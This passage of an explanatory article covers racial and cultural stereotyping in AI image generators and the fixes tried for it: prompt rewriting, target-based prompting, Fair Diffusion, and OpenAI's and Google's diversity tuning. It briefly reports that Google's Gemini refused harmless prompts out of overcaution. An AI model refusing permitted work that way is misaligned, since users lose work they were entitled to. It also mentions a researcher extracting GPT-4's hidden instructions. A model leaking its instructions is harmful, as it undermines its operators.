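| What the prompt named | Index, original prompt | Index, rewritten prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
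| A nationality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% |
| A job | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% |
| An adjective | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% |

These are large reductions, but the rewriting also removed some of the culture. The rewritten Bangladeshi prompt specified a confident, smartly dressed person in a city, reflecting the country's "diversity and modernity". Cityscapes, social events and corporate offices replaced markets and rural scenes. The rewrite also raised the person's social class. Most Bangladeshis live in rural areas, so showing an office worker in every picture would be more flattering but still narrow.

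Barve and colleagues acknowledge that the new pictures were more generic. Their index can't measure that loss because every question is about negative stereotypes, so a picture of an empty room would get a perfect score of 0. GPT-4o used the same list of problems to rewrite the prompts and to judge the results. Two of the researchers checked its labels for 90 sets of pictures and agreed with 88 percent of them, which supports the accuracy of the labels but doesn't show whether the list covers the right problems.

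Rewriting changed the settings more than the people. "A musician" still produced a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert. Dietitians were still all women and furious people all men. For "a felon", the index fell from 0.77 to 0.33, but the pictures seemed to match the subject less closely.

The researchers also asked 17 people in the United States to compare pictures from the two versions. In 153 comparisons, they preferred the rewritten prompt 72 times and the original 66 times, and were undecided 15 times. Some said they wanted diversity but still expected familiar details. One participant, who was unsure what Bangladeshis look like, pictured Indian friends and expected dark skin and facial hair, so images that matched this user's perceived reality would have been based on a guess.

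Barve and colleagues point out that not every stereotypical detail is harmful. A picture of a sushi chef in traditional clothes may be accurate, and removing such details from every picture would oversimplify cultures in a different way. The effect of rewriting prompts depends heavily on the rewriter's instructions, since prompt revision in commercial systems can also add stereotypes.

### Letting the user choose the shares

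General requests for variety can be unpredictable, as the mixed results of asking for "a different" story showed. Nizam and Davis built a system that specifies the mix instead. They call it target-based prompting, and it works in four steps:

1. The user chooses a target, such as equal shares, official statistics for a country or the user's own figures.
2. GPT-4o lists the relevant groups and their shares, with sources and a confidence score. If it finds no reliable statistics, the system uses equal shares of the six Fitzpatrick skin types unless the user chooses otherwise.
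3. The system writes a prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and divides the pictures between them. A group with a 30 percent share gets 15 pictures out of 50.
4. Software measures the skin tones in the results, so that the user can compare them with the target.

This system doesn't decide which target is fair. It makes the choice explicit, so that other people can see and dispute it. The researchers score the results with this formula:

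error = sum of (observed share − target share)²

Skin tones are grouped into light, medium and dark. If the target is a third of each, a set of pictures that matches it exactly scores 0, and a set that shows only one tone scores 0.67.

The average error for 30 jobs in Realistic Vision 5.1 fell from 0.129 to 0.030 when the target was equal shares. The share of dark-skinned faces in high-prestige jobs rose from under 2 percent to 30 percent. The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because the paper gives a starting error of 0.179 for the high-prestige jobs, but the skin tones it reports for them imply at least 0.22. Errors also fell in three other models, all old.

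The method also worked for prompts about poverty, bringing the skin types close to equal shares for "someone struggling financially" and "a person without stable housing". That weakens the link between dark skin and poverty in the images, but the study didn't examine other signs of class, and its prompts asked for headshots, which show little of a person's surroundings.

Naming a group in the prompt may also change the clothes, setting or expression, a possibility that Nizam and Davis raise but didn't test. For the Indian families, a system could get the right number of Muslim families by adding "Muslim" to 3 of the 20 prompts. If all three pictures showed the same prayer caps and mosque through the window, the shares would be correct but the depictions would be flattened. The opposite can happen in text, as with the Muslim character in *Fabula* who differed only in name.

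Users can also choose a target that excludes some groups. The researchers tested how well the system followed instructions by setting targets in which most or all of the pictures showed one group. They acknowledge that someone could misuse this control.

### Corrections that overshoot

For comparison, Nizam and Davis tested two earlier methods that also act through the prompt. EntiGen adds fixed wording about identity, and ITI-GEN learns its additions from reference pictures. Both left skin tones further from equal shares than they were without correction, with average errors of 0.378 for EntiGen and 0.335 for ITI-GEN. With EntiGen, 78 percent of the faces in high-prestige jobs and 93 percent of those in low-prestige jobs had dark skin.

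Nizam and Davis attribute this to the captions in training data. People seldom mention light skin in captions because they treat it as the norm, so the model learns little about the phrase "light skin" and adding it to a prompt has little effect. Captions mention dark skin more often, and the model responds strongly to "dark skin" in a prompt. If they are right, people's tendency to mention what they don't see as the norm can spoil a correction as well as cause the original bias.

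A third method, Fair Diffusion, acts inside the image model. To ordinary guidance it adds a second push, towards or away from an attribute such as dark skin. In simplified form:

corrected prediction = guided prediction + *s* × (prediction with attribute − prediction without prompt)

The value of *s* sets the strength and direction of the extra push. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so ordinary users of closed commercial systems can't apply it.

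| Prestige of the job | Error with no correction | Error with Fair Diffusion | Error with target-based prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Moderate | 0.122 | 0.009 | 0.027 |
| Low | 0.087 | 0.170 | 0.039 |

Fair Diffusion was the best method for jobs of moderate prestige but made the results for low-prestige jobs worse. The model already gave many of those workers dark skin, and the correction gave it to more of them. If a correction turns a random third of the faces dark, a share that started at 2 percent becomes 35 percent, close to the target, but one that started at 48 percent becomes 65 percent. A correction needs to account for the model's existing output for each prompt.

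These tests covered skin tone. Pushing a model's outputs towards dark skin can't teach it what a kitchen in Odisha looks like, but further training on varied pictures of Indian kitchens might. Later stages of training can remove variety again, as they did in the language model Olmo 3, so developers who add varied pictures would need to measure variety in the finished product.

### Diversity instructions in commercial products

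Companies have also built corrections into their products. OpenAI announced one for DALL-E 2 in July 2022, according to *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026). It applied to prompts about people that did not specify race or gender, and its stated purpose was to reflect the diversity of the world's population.

In December 2023, the researcher Derek Leben extracted instructions from GPT-4 that set a different target. The model had to state people's gender and ancestry in its image descriptions and give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". More than a third of the world's people live in India or China, so giving each ancestry an equal share wouldn't reflect the world's population. By January 2024, the rule was no longer in the instructions.

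Popular AI also collected complaints from users, including one from a developer who asked DALL-E 3 in January 2024 for a picture of a child called Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, and the developer asked whether the system could leave ethnicity unspecified. One complaint doesn't show how often this happened, but it does show that an instruction about diversity can become a list of labels, which may change the children's faces but nothing else about their lives.

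Google's attempt at diversity failed more publicly. In February 2024, it suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, about three weeks after launching it. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported criticism from Elon Musk and others over the race of historical figures. Richter and colleagues mention pictures of Indigenous people in German Second World War uniforms. They call such pictures inaccurate and also morally repellent, because the pictures show minorities as soldiers of a regime that murdered members of minority groups.

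The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

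Raghavan distinguished general prompts, which should produce a range of people, from prompts that name a type of person or a cultural or historical context, which should produce an accurate picture. This distinction works for German soldiers in 1943, because historians know who they were. It doesn't settle the case of "a family at home in India", which names a cultural context but would need a range of families to be depicted accurately. In his post, Raghavan promised extensive testing before Google restored the feature, but he gave no measurements and didn't explain whether the tuning had changed the prompts or the image model.

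### What OpenAI has promised and measured

OpenAI published measurements when it replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. For OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company ran prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person" 20 times each and recorded the apparent race of the people in the pictures. These are the results for prompts about one person:

| Race category | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o image generation |
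|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI reports that the newer system showed less bias on all its metrics, but a single score for variety can rise even as some groups become rarer. Most of the added variety came from a larger share of Black people, while the share of East Asians fell. Indians made up 2 percent of the people depicted, although India has more than a sixth of the world's population.

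One of the metrics is also lenient. It measures the share of prompts that produced more than one race or gender in 20 pictures, so a prompt passes with a single exception. Of the prompts about one person, 85 percent passed for race but only 46 percent for gender, which means that more than half produced the same gender in all 20 pictures. Men made up 79 percent of the people overall.

OpenAI also checked for mistakes like Gemini's. It used prompts for which it expected no variation in race, such as "The founding fathers", and the share of correct results rose from 92 percent for DALL-E 3 to 97 percent. Another of these prompts was "A stereotypical Indian person", but many people from Nagaland and other northeastern Indian states look more like their neighbours in Southeast Asia than like the Indians in most films. A test that allows only one racial category could count an accurate picture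 of them as an error.

The document says that there is no single correct balance and that the model should show "a relevant range of possibilities". It doesn't commit OpenAI to matching any population. OpenAI's eventual goal is for vague prompts to produce pictures that fit the user's location. Someone in Mumbai who asks for "a family at home" might then get an Indian family without naming the country. But the system couldn't determine from the location whether to show a Muslim or a Hindu family, or a one-room home or a large apartment. OpenAI planned to add more diverse examples to the later stages of training, but the document doesn't mention social class or report any measurements of how the model depicts homes and clothes.

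OpenAI's more recent safety documents contain less about representation. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, measure how well the company's safeguards stop sexual, violent, hateful and other prohibited pictures. Neither measures how the models represent race, gender, culture or class, and neither repeats the goal of fitting pictures to the user's location.

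The April release of ChatGPT's image generator is better at writing in non-Latin scripts, according to the Engadget headline *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*, so a shop sign in Hindi is less likely to be gibberish. This improvement matters for depicting culture, but it doesn't show whether the shop or its customers look right.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, and *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools. The 2025 measurements covered a much older model, and the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no figures showing whether East Asians and Indians are still as rare in OpenAI's pictures.
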